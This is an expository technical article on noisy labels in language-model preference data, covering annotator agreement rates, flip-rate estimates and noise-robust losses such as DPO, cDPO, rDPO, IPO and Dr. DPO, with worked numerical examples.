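# Noise-robust preference optimization and label filtering

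## Preference pairs, direct preference optimization and how noisy the labels are

Preference optimization is a stage of training large language models in which developers collect judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better, then adjust the model to produce responses more like the better ones. They record each judgment as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Some labels come from paid annotators and some from other language models. A sizeable share are wrong or close to arbitrary, and a wrong label pushes the model towards the worse response.

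One such pair comes from the dialogue data Anthropic released in 2022. The prompt asks how to study efficiently for a test. One response reads, in full, "That's a tough one." The other advises the user to break the material into parts, review it regularly, avoid distractions and rest. The label marks the first response as chosen. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as an example of an incorrect preference.

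Other labels are arbitrary, as in a second pair from the same paper, where the labels could be swapped without losing anything. The user wants help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user wants.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) on the Anthropic team that collected the data, includes a disputed case. The pair comes from a hand-written evaluation set and responds to a question about how a US presidential election works. One response admits ignorance and suggests Google. The other explains the Electoral College over several paragraphs but gets some of the numbers wrong (it gives 270 as the number of electors, when there are 538). The official label favours the response that admits ignorance.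 Someone who did not check the figures would pick the explanation, and so might someone who did check but valued the rest of it.

### From a pair to a training loss

To learn from such records, a developer needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses to the chance that a judge picks one of them. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that

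P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a reward r. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. The difference r(chosen) − r(rejected) is the reward gap. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the Anthropic data and averaged their gaps for each pair. The test-studying pair had an average gap of −5.86, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% for the recorded label and a loss of about 5.9, even though the ten models had trained on that label. The running pair had a gap of 0.003 and a loss of 0.69, the same loss as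 for a 50% probability. For a pair in which the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address, the gap was 9.16 and the loss was almost zero.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal: maximize the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. A parameter β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model for this goal has a known form,

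π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit margin,

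m = β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)].

The quantity m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, scaled by β. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m), which is the reward-model loss with m in place of the reward gap.

Wrong labels can have a disproportionate effect on the gradient. Each update raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to σ(−m). In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert annotates this weight as "how wrong" the model is. At the start of training the model is a copy of the reference, so m is 0 and the weight is one half for every pair. As the model learns the pattern that most labels share, margins rise on correctly labelled pairs and tend to fall on mislabelled ones. At m = 3 the weight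 is 0.05, and at m = −3 it is 0.95, about twenty times as much. If one label in ten is wrong and the margins have reached those values, the one mislabelled pair carries more weight than the nine correctly labelled pairs together (0.95 against 0.43).

A label that the model confidently contradicts therefore gets the largest weight in the gradient, though the size of the full step also depends on the two texts. If the label is right, this is what a developer wants, since the model has the most to learn from that pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weighting could make the language model degenerate. However, the loss cannot distinguish a hard, correctly labelled pair from a mislabelled one.

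### What counts as noise

The simplest model of wrong labels has one parameter, the flip rate ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, define ε as the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of the true preference. They assume ε is below one half and the same for every pair.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, instead call a label noisy when it contradicts the ordering of a gold reward model, a scoring model that an experiment treats as the truth. The two definitions can give quite different noise rates for the same dataset. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the true preference as a draw from the Bradley-Terry model, so a judge sometimes picks the lower-scored response even when no label has been flipped. If every pair had a score gap of 1, the flip rate could be zero while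 27% of labels contradicted the gold ordering.

The gold model's judgments are correct only by assumption. Gao and colleagues trained their 11-billion-parameter gold model on the human preference pairs from the same datasets they later studied, so any systematic error in those pairs could carry over into its judgments. They also use it to compute the win rate, the usual measure of success. This is the share of held-out test prompts on which the tuned model's response beats that of a comparison model, in their case the model before preference training. Other studies use human judges or a strong language model to decide which response is better.

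Injected noise consists of errors that an experimenter adds at a known rate, for instance by swapping the labels on a random 20% of pairs. Natural noise consists of the errors already in the dataset, at an unknown rate. The obvious way to estimate the natural rate is to have two people label the same pairs and count how often they agree.

### How often annotators agree

Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that Anthropic researchers and the company's crowdworkers had "poor average agreement (about 63%)", a figure that recurs in later papers. The crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two responses at each turn. The team selected them largely for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement. It also did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with links that did not work. The 63% is based on about 320 comparisons,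 and the team suspected that this sample was poor because its reward models also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

Agreement was higher at OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the screened contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A separate, unscreened group agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarization, a narrower task, the researchers themselves agreed on 73% of pairs.

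Gao and colleagues gathered published disagreement rates from about 15% to 41% and concluded that 20–40% of the preference pairs in use are noisy. However, only one entry in their table concerns human annotators, at 19–37% on a question-answering benchmark. The others describe AI judges (15% to about 41%) and reward models (21% to 37%). When these models are compared with human labels, the disagreement rate combines the model's mistakes with the annotators'.

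Newer measurements are similar. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automatic method for generating preference data, found human agreement of nearly 80% on 300 sampled pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), people compared responses to their own past queries, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when the first verdict had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better". The sample was small, with 75 comparisons, and treating them as independent gives an interval of roughly 57% to 79%. Still, the study had selected pairs with substantial differences, and people were judging answers to their own questions, both of which should have made consistent judgments easier.

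Agreement rates are not directly comparable across label formats. *SocialArena* (2026) offered its annotators four labels instead of two. All three annotators agreed on 39% of items, and two of the three agreed on another 53%.

Several papers measure agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance; the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. For MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotations each, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 and diverging preferences on about 39% of pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, but that figure covers only the labels left after filtering, which kept the three annotations per pair that agreed most and discarded pairs on which even those three were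 far apart. The same paper lists 0.878 for the dataset's predecessor after similar processing, whereas *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports 0.489 for the predecessor's raw labels.

### From agreement to a flip rate

Disagreement of 27% does not mean that 27% of labels are wrong. When two annotators disagree on a two-way choice, one of them is right. When they agree, both may be wrong. If each errs independently at rate ε, they agree when both are right, with probability (1 − ε)², or both wrong, with probability ε². The sum is

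agreement = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

Solving for ε with 72.6% agreement gives about 0.16. That is one wrong label in six, well below the disagreement rate.

The formula also assumes that every pair is equally easy to get wrong, which the running example and the refusal example make implausible. At the opposite extreme, annotators always get some pairs right and guess at random on the rest. Two annotators who guess at random disagree half the time, so a 27.4% disagreement rate means that they guess on 54.8% of pairs. Half of those labels are wrong, so the average flip rate is 0.27. If annotators err independently on each pair and no pair is worse than a coin toss, the true average lies between the formula's value and 0.27.

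| Agreement | Who agreed | ε if all pairs are equally hard | ε if pairs are either clear or coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | researchers and crowdworkers, Bai and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 72.6% | OpenAI's training labelers | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 77.3% | OpenAI's held-out labelers | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| about 80% | annotators in *TaP* | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The first row is the least reliable because it compares two different groups, Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers. If the researchers had made no mistakes, the crowdworkers' flip rate would be 0.37, however their errors were distributed. In every row, the real flip rate could be higher than the table suggests because annotators can share mistakes. Two annotators who both prefer the fluent, inaccurate account of the Electoral College agree with each other and are both wrong. In *TaP*, language models acting as annotators agreed with one another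 more than 90% of the time. The formula would convert that to a flip rate of about 0.05, but models with similar training plausibly make similar mistakes.

These rates are also for a single annotator. A majority vote of three people who each err independently at a rate of 0.16 is wrong only about 7% of the time. If an experimenter adds noise by flipping a random 20% of the labels in a dataset that already has a natural error rate of 0.16, about 30% of the labels end up wrong, because some of the flips correct wrong labels.

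This arithmetic assumes that each pair has one right answer, which annotators try to report but sometimes get wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dispute this for many judgments. One annotator in a dataset they examined saw the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. This case is extreme and concerns scores instead of pairs, but a flip rate can't describe it because the annotator probably had no settled preference. People may also disagree without making an error, because they want different things from a response.

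Developers who accept the assumption, at least as an approximation, can deal with bad labels in two ways. They can keep the labels and make the loss more robust to them, as conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) do with an assumed value of ε. Or they can clean the data by scoring each pair for reliability, then dropping the doubtful pairs or reversing their labels. Advocates of cleaning sometimes claim that a small curated set can match or beat a much larger noisy one.

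## Theory for a known, uniform flip rate: label smoothing and unbiased correction

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that labels flip independently, all at the same rate ε, and that the developer knows ε. Three training losses follow from these assumptions: the noisy-likelihood loss, cDPO and rDPO. All three start training in the same direction, but they treat a label differently once the model's prediction contradicts it.

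The DPO loss for a pair with margin m is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the margin, so ℓ(−m) is the loss for the same pair with its label reversed.

### Three losses from one assumption

A record that a beats b can arise in two ways. Either the true preference was for a and the label survived, or it was for b and a flip reversed the label. The model assigns these events probabilities of (1 − ε)σ(m) and εσ(−m), and the noisy-likelihood loss is the negative log of their sum:

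−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

This is ordinary maximum likelihood, with the labelling errors included in the model.

cDPO averages two losses instead of two probabilities:

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m).

cDPO amounts to training on every pair twice, once as recorded with weight 1 − ε and once reversed with weight ε. In classification, this is called label smoothing because it replaces a target of 1 for the recorded label with 1 − ε. Chowdhury and colleagues credit cDPO to Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper and described the method in 2023. Wang and colleagues use the same formula to train reward models.

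Jensen's inequality connects the two losses. The logarithm is concave, so the log of a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the logs:

log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)] ≥ (1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m).

Negating both sides reverses the inequality, so the cDPO loss is never smaller than the noisy-likelihood loss. Minimizing the cDPO loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the noisy-likelihood loss. The two are equal at m = 0, and the gap between them grows as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. With ε = 0.1 and m = −5, the noisy-likelihood loss is 2.25 and the cDPO loss is 4.51. The noisy-likelihood loss never exceeds −log ε, about 2.3 here, while the cDPO loss keeps rising as m falls. The bound is therefore loosest on pairs with large negative margins, where the model's ranking is opposite to the label, and mislabelled pairs tend to be among these.

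rDPO starts from a different goal. Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that they could compute from noisy labels but whose average over the random flips would equal the DPO loss on clean labels. Their solution subtracts the reversed pair where cDPO adds it, and then rescales:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The proof takes a few lines. Let m be the margin in favour of the truly preferred response. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the formula applies as it stands. With probability ε the label is wrong and m changes sign. The average over the two cases is

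{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−m) − εℓ(m)]} / (1 − 2ε).

The two ℓ(−m) terms cancel. The coefficient of ℓ(m) is (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε and cancels the denominator. This leaves ℓ(m), the loss on the clean label.

The proof doesn't depend on ℓ being a logarithm, so the same correction works for other losses. Chowdhury and colleagues apply it to reward models, to the squared and hinge losses that some alternatives to DPO use, and, in a generalized form, to rankings of more than two responses.

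They present unbiasedness as an advantage over both cDPO and the noisy-likelihood loss. The noisy-likelihood loss is biased, since its average over the flips differs from the clean loss, but this matters less for training because, with enough data, its minimum is still in the right place. In their experiments, rDPO beat cDPO on both deliberately flipped labels and unaltered dialogue data, but they did not test the noisy-likelihood loss.

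### What happens to a single pair

The DPO loss has a convenient property: ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m. Substituting this into the formulas gives

cDPO = ℓ(m) + εm, and rDPO = ℓ(m) − εm / (1 − 2ε).

The cDPO and rDPO losses each equal the DPO loss plus a term that is linear in the margin m. This term penalizes larger margins in cDPO and rewards them in rDPO. DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m). cDPO lowers that weight by ε for every pair, and rDPO raises it by ε / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 when ε = 0.1.

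The noisy-likelihood weight has a different form. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is right, given the model's current margin:

c = (1 − ε)σ(m) / [(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

The weight is c − σ(m). At ε = 0.1 the four losses compare as follows.

| Loss | Weight at m = −5 | Weight at m = 0 | Weight at m = +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| cDPO | 0.89 | 0.40 | −0.09 |
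| rDPO | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Noisy likelihood | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

At the start of training, every margin is zero and the four losses differ only by a constant factor. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, largely cancels such factors, so the first steps should be almost identical. The steps begin to differ as the margins spread out.

Under cDPO, the weight reaches zero when σ(−m) = ε, or m = log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1 this is about 2.2, the margin at which the model gives the recorded label a probability of 90%. Beyond that point the weight is negative and training pushes the margin back down. At m = −5, however, cDPO still gives the pair a weight of 0.89, only slightly less than plain DPO does, so it protects against wrong labels almost entirely by limiting how large the margin grows.

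The rDPO weight never falls below 0.125, so every pair keeps influencing training, however large its margin. The loss also has no lower bound, falling from −0.62 at m = 5 to −12.5 at m = 100. On a finite dataset, a flexible enough model could reduce the training loss forever by raising the margin on every pair, including the mislabelled ones. Chowdhury and colleagues exclude this case in their theory by limiting the size of the parameters. In practice, developers train for a limited number of steps, which has a similar effect.

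The correction also makes the loss noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the variance of the version without the division by 1 − 2ε. With the division, the loss for a single pair has a standard deviation of |m|√(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.375|m| at a flip rate of 0.1 and 2.4|m| at 0.4.

rDPO gives a mislabelled pair even more weight than DPO does, but its correction works across pairs. In the earlier example, one label in ten is wrong and the margins are 3 and −3. We now also assume that all ten pairs affect the same parameters.

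| Loss | Nine correct pairs | One mislabelled pair | Net push towards the better responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.43 | 0.95 | −0.53 |
| cDPO | −0.47 | 0.85 | −1.33 |
| rDPO | 1.55 | 1.08 | +0.47 |
| Noisy likelihood | 0.38 | 0.26 | +0.12 |

If all ten labels had been correct, plain DPO would have produced a net push of +0.47, the same as rDPO produces with one wrong label. The extra 0.125 on each of the nine correct pairs exactly offsets the effect of the wrong one. This offset depends on the pairs having something in common. If the mislabelled pair is so unusual that training on the other pairs doesn't affect it, nothing offsets its weight of 1.08, and the model learns the error faster with rDPO than with DPO.

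Only the noisy-likelihood loss gives little weight to a label that the model confidently contradicts. At m = −5, the model assigns the recorded preference a probability of 0.7%, while the probability of a flip is 10%, so a flip is a much more likely explanation. The label then has about a 6% chance of being right, and its weight is 0.05. The weight peaks at 0.5 near m = −1.1 and falls on both sides.

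If we set m to −5.86, the reward gap of the mislabelled pair about studying for a test, the pair's weight would be about 0.02 under the noisy-likelihood loss and almost 1 under the ordinary reward-model loss. But a correct label that contradicts a confident, mistaken model would get the same small weight, and the model might never learn from it. The noisy-likelihood loss is also not convex in m, so training can produce different final models depending on which pairs the model learns early.

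### Fitted preferences with unlimited data

The three losses also disagree about where training should end up. Suppose that people truly prefer response a to response b 80% of the time, that the flip rate is 0.2, and that the dataset contains unlimited labels for this comparison. The recorded share of labels for a is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Plain DPO fits the recorded share, so it ends at σ(m) = 0.68. cDPO mixes in the reversed labels and ends at 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.61. rDPO recovers the true value of 0.80 because its average equals the clean loss. The noisy-likelihood loss also gives 0.80, because its predicted recorded share, 0.2 + 0.6σ(m), equals 0.68 only when σ(m) = 0.8.

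cDPO thus ends further from the truth than the uncorrected loss, even though it uses the correct flip rate. The flips have already pulled the recorded share towards one half by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and smoothing applies the same factor again. Whatever cDPO gains must come from its restraint on finite data, because on average it makes the distortion worse.

All the losses still rank a above b, because the recorded share, ε + (1 − 2ε)p, is above one half whenever the true preference p is, if ε is below one half. Uniform flips therefore weaken the preferences a model learns without reversing them, as long as the data are plentiful and the model is free to fit each comparison.

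The weakening can still matter. The margin m is β times a log ratio, so training multiplies the odds of producing a instead of b by exp(m/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, this factor is about a million for the true preference of 0.80, about 1,900 for plain DPO's 0.68, and about 80 for cDPO's 0.61. A developer could partly compensate by lowering β, which lets the model move further from the reference. But no single β would restore the margin for every pair, because flips compress strong preferences more than weak ones. At ε = 0.2, plain DPO keeps 59% of the margin for a true preference of 0.6 and only 41% for one of 0.95.

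Recovering the right strength depends on knowing ε. If the true flip rate is 0.2 but the developer assumes another value, the same example gives these results.

| Assumed flip rate | Probability fitted by cDPO | Probability fitted by rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | no minimum |

If rDPO assumes too low a flip rate, its correction is incomplete but still improves on plain DPO. If it assumes too high a rate, it exaggerates preferences, and once the assumed rate passes 0.32 in this example, the loss has no minimum even with unlimited data. cDPO never reaches the right answer, but it degrades gently whether the assumed rate is too low or too high.

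The labels for one comparison are not enough to determine the flip rate ε. A recorded share of 0.68 could come from a true preference of 0.8 and a flip rate of 0.2, from a true preference of 0.68 and no flips, or from unanimous preferences and a flip rate of 0.32. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known ε in their theory and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice.

Many developers encounter this choice as a setting in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library. An older version of the *TRL documentation* describes both cDPO and rDPO, with one argument, label_smoothing, that sets the assumed noise probability for either. The 2026 *DPO Trainer* page lists that argument only for rDPO and for an unrelated loss called EXO. The default is zero, and the page gives 0.1 as a typical value for rDPO. That value is below the range of 0.16 to 0.27 that OpenAI's agreement figures imply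 for a single annotator, so if those figures are representative, the typical setting underestimates the noise, which is the safer error.

### One label per pair, and a bound on the margin

Most preference datasets contain only one label for each pair, so the recorded share is either 0 or 1, and plain DPO can always reduce its loss by increasing the margin. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a true preference that is also 0.8. With three labels, all three favour the better response 51% of the time. When this happens, the best possible DPO solution gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model no longer restrains the result.

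This happens even without flips, but a flip makes it worse because the response that loses all its probability may be the better one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the older procedure is less affected because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and the final model closer to the reference, and that DPO loses this protection.

Their alternative, IPO, uses a squared loss with a fixed target. In terms of the implicit margin, and leaving out a constant factor, it is

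(m − 1/2)².

For a pair with one label, IPO's margin stops at 0.5. In the IPO paper's notation, the unscaled log ratio stops at 1/(2τ), where τ corresponds to β, so a stronger penalty does keep the model closer to the reference. The paper includes a toy problem with three possible responses and one label for each of the three pairs, in which one response beat both others. DPO put all its probability on the winner at every τ tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was large.

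IPO bounds the margin m more tightly than cDPO, whose limit is 2.2 at ε = 0.1, and it needs no estimate of the flip rate. But it does not down-weight labels that conflict with the model's ranking. Its gradient weight is 1 − 2m, which rises from 1 at m = 0 to 11 at m = −5, so a mislabelled pair has more influence the lower its margin. Margins as low as −5 should be rare, since IPO keeps every pair near 0.5.

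IPO uses a squared loss, so with unlimited data, uniform flips shrink every margin it fits by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. On the comparison of a and b, the fitted margin is the recorded share minus one half, which is 0.30 without flips and 0.18 at a flip rate of 0.2. A developer can undo this shrinkage exactly by multiplying β by 1 − 2ε. Applying Chowdhury and colleagues' correction to the squared loss also undoes the shrinkage. The corrected loss is still a parabola, with its lowest point at 1/(2(1 − 2ε)) instead of 1/2, so it has a minimum on a single pair. rDPO's loss has no lower bound there because it combines the correction with the logistic loss, a problem that other losses can avoid.

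### Choosing the smoothing parameter

Since cDPO distorts the average, it can only be justified by lower variance. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) analyse this trade-off in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*. They assume that no labels are flipped, but each label is still a noisy guide to the true preference p because it is a single draw from p. Their smoothing parameter α corresponds to ε in the cDPO formula. With α = 0, the gradient from one label is right on average but varies a great deal. With α = 1/2, the gradient is the same whichever response the label favours, so it has no variance and carries no information.

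The value of α that minimizes the expected squared error of the gradient is

α = 2p(1 − p).

For p = 0.8 this is 0.32, which cuts the squared error of the target by almost two thirds, from 0.16 without smoothing to 0.058. Huang and colleagues also consider a stricter criterion, under which a gradient is correct only if it matches the true one exactly. The best α is then the smaller of p and 1 − p. With p = 0.8 and α = 0.2, the target is exactly 0.8 whenever the label favours the better response, which happens 80% of the time. Under either criterion, the best amount of smoothing rises from almost none for a near-certain preference to the maximum for an evenly split one, so one value for the whole dataset cannot suit every pair.

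These optima apply to the gradient from a single label, but training averages over many labels, which reduces variance but not bias. For the average of ten labels on the same comparison, the α that minimizes squared error falls from 0.32 to about 0.08, and for a hundred labels it is below 0.01. Smoothing is therefore harder to justify when a model can learn more about one pair from similar pairs.

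Nobody knows p for an individual pair, so Huang and colleagues estimate something close to it during training. Their method sorts pairs into bins by the model's confidence. In each bin, it keeps a running count of how often the model's preferred response differs from the recorded label and uses that frequency as α. This needs no extra passes through the model, since training already computes the predictions. If the model is confident and the labels usually agree with it, α stays small.

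The adaptive version also converges to a probability below the true preference. For p = 0.8, the disagreement frequency is 0.2 and the fitted probability ends at 0.68. Plain DPO reaches the same value when 20% of the labels are flipped, because smoothing and flipping move the fitted probability toward 0.5 in the same way. Huang and colleagues regard this underestimate as a benefit, since it keeps the gradients stable.

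Huang and colleagues tested the two formulas for α on simulated logistic regressions with known true probabilities. The training sets were small for the number of parameters, with 50 examples for 20 parameters or 1,000 for 500. Setting α to the smaller of p and 1 − p gave the lowest average test loss, and the squared-error formula gave the steadiest results. Smoothing should help most in these conditions, where variance dominates. They think language models are in a similar position because they have so many parameters. This is plausible but hard to verify, since a pretrained model does not learn each preference from scratch. On language models of 7 and 15 billion parameters, they describe the adaptive method as competitive with DPO.

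### The cost in extra data

Even a perfect correction cannot restore the information that flips destroy. In the running example, the recorded share is 0.18 above one half instead of 0.30. Detecting a difference 0.6 times as large takes about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels. In general, flips multiply the difference by 1 − 2ε, so detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the same factor applies to rDPO. With n pairs and d parameters, the error in the fitted parameters is at most of order

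(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

The same expression, with further constants, bounds the gap between the tuned model's expected reward and the best possible. rDPO on noisy labels therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels to reach a given reward.

| Flip rate | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels | Value of 1,000 noisy pairs in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.6 times | 640 |
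| 0.16 | 2.2 times | 462 |
| 0.27 | 4.7 times | 212 |
| 0.40 | 25 times | 40 |

This gives some theoretical support to the idea that a small clean dataset can match a larger noisy one. At the flip rates of 0.16 to 0.27 inferred for OpenAI's training labelers, a clean dataset would need between a fifth and a half as many pairs. It could match the noisy one with a hundredth as many only if the flip rate were about 0.45. A reduction larger than the flip rate explains would have to come from something else, such as better responses or a better choice of prompts.

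Besides a known flip rate, the theorem's reward bound requires a log-linear policy, a model in which the log probability of a response is, apart from a normalizing constant, a weighted sum of fixed features. A language model fits this description if training adjusts only its last layer. The starting model's responses must also vary in every feature direction that matters for reward. If they never vary in tone, for example, we cannot learn from the data which tone people prefer. For neural networks whose features change during training, Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the parameters includes an extra term that does not vanish as n grows.

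The rDPO theorem gives an upper bound on the error, so a real training run might need fewer pairs than the factor implies. The theorem compares rDPO on noisy labels with DPO on clean labels and gives no bound for plain DPO on noisy labels, so it does not show that the correction helps.

Im and Li (2025) fill part of this gap in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They study uncorrected losses, including DPO, IPO and the hinge loss SLiC, after a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They measure error as the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

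In their setting, the model reads a prompt and chooses between two single-token responses. Prompts belong to one of two groups, and the correct response depends on the group. Inside the model each prompt is a point on a sphere in d dimensions, and each group clusters around its own direction. A parameter γ describes how tightly the points cluster. With N training examples and groups that are far enough apart, the theorem holds with high probability as long as ε stays below one half by at least a constant times

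((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N).

The error is then at most a constant times exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))). This expression does not contain ε, so wrong labels do not weaken the guarantee up to the threshold. At d = 4,096, the size of the internal representation in some of Meta's Llama models, the exponent is about −82 for γ = 0.5 but only about −4 for γ = 0.1, so the guarantee depends heavily on how cleanly the model separates the two groups.

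Rearranging the condition shows that the number of examples required grows as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor for rDPO, even though Im and Li's losses, unlike rDPO, contain no correction. A likely reason is that all pairs have nearly the same weight early in training, so wrong labels cancel some of the right ones in each update. The large weights on contradicted pairs appear only later, outside the range of the theorem. If this explanation is right, stopping early protects against wrong labels, at least for ranking.

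The guarantee no longer applies when the flip rate is close to one half, and the expected error climbs almost linearly towards 50%. How soon accuracy declines depends on the data. Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements from Anthropic's collection of personality tests, with up to half of the labels swapped. For statements about willingness to make acausal trades, the average internal representations of the two groups were 18.3 units apart, and accuracy fell little until the noise was heavy. For statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, the distance was 5.1, and accuracy began to decline steadily much sooner. Among three Llama models, those with larger distances also tolerated more noise.

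Im and Li suggest that developers measure this separation before training and use a noise-aware loss if it is low. They expect the theorem to hold with the average flip rate when rates vary from pair to pair, though their argument is based only on how many labels are wrong, not on which pairs are mislabeled. Ranking two single-token answers is also much simpler than writing a good response. Im and Li leave noise-robust versions of DPO to future work, and neither their theorem nor Chowdhury and colleagues' compares rDPO with plain DPO on the same noisy labels.

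## Theory for unknown or uneven noise: losses that reweight or relabel single pairs

A single flip rate implies that annotators mislabel easy and hard pairs equally often. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reject this assumption in *When Human Preferences Flip* because the chance of a mistake depends on what the annotator is reading. We would expect more mistakes when the two responses are nearly equal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their "slightly better" judgments less often than their "much better" ones.

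The Bradley-Terry model already accounts for some of this. If careful judges would split 55 to 45 over two responses, 45% of the labels favour the less popular response without anyone making a mistake, and DPO fits a small margin. The model does not account for errors that depend on a feature of the text, such as length. Suppose that the better response is longer in 80% of pairs, and that annotators are biased towards longer responses. They mislabel 10% of these pairs, but 40% of the pairs whose better response is shorter. The average flip rate is then 0.16, the value that OpenAI's agreement figures imply if all pairs are equally hard. If careful judges would be unanimous on every pair, rDPO with ε = 0.16 assigns a probability of only 0.65 to the better response when it is shorter, and the rDPO loss has no minimum when it is longer.

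Several newer losses don't require the developer to specify a flip rate. They adjust each pair's influence during training, mostly according to how well the model's current preference matches the label.

### Weights that follow the model's agreement

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, which replaces the average DPO loss with

−β′ log mean[exp(−ℓ(m)/β′)].

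Here ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) as before, the mean runs over the dataset, and β′ is a new parameter, separate from β. Since exp(−ℓ(m)) is just σ(m), differentiating gives each pair's usual gradient an extra factor,

w = σ(m)^(1/β′) / mean[σ(m)^(1/β′)].

At the default β′ = 1, this factor is proportional to σ(m), the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. It is 148 times smaller at m = −5 than at m = 5. DPO's own weight σ(−m) still applies, so the full weight before normalization is σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = −5. Strongly contradicted pairs therefore contribute very little to the update. A larger β′ brings the loss closer to DPO, and a smaller one gives contradicted pairs even less weight.

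The objective of Wu and colleagues weights pairs to make the log-likelihood as large as possible, which is the best case, although they misleadingly describe the method as optimizing against "worst-case pairwise scenarios". Ordinary distributionally robust optimization trains against the weights that make the loss as large as possible. In their toy example of two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the pair with the lower loss gets almost all the weight at β′ = 0.1. A true worst-case loss would concentrate on the other pair, and on mislabelled pairs in general, so their formula is the sensible choice for tolerating wrong labels.

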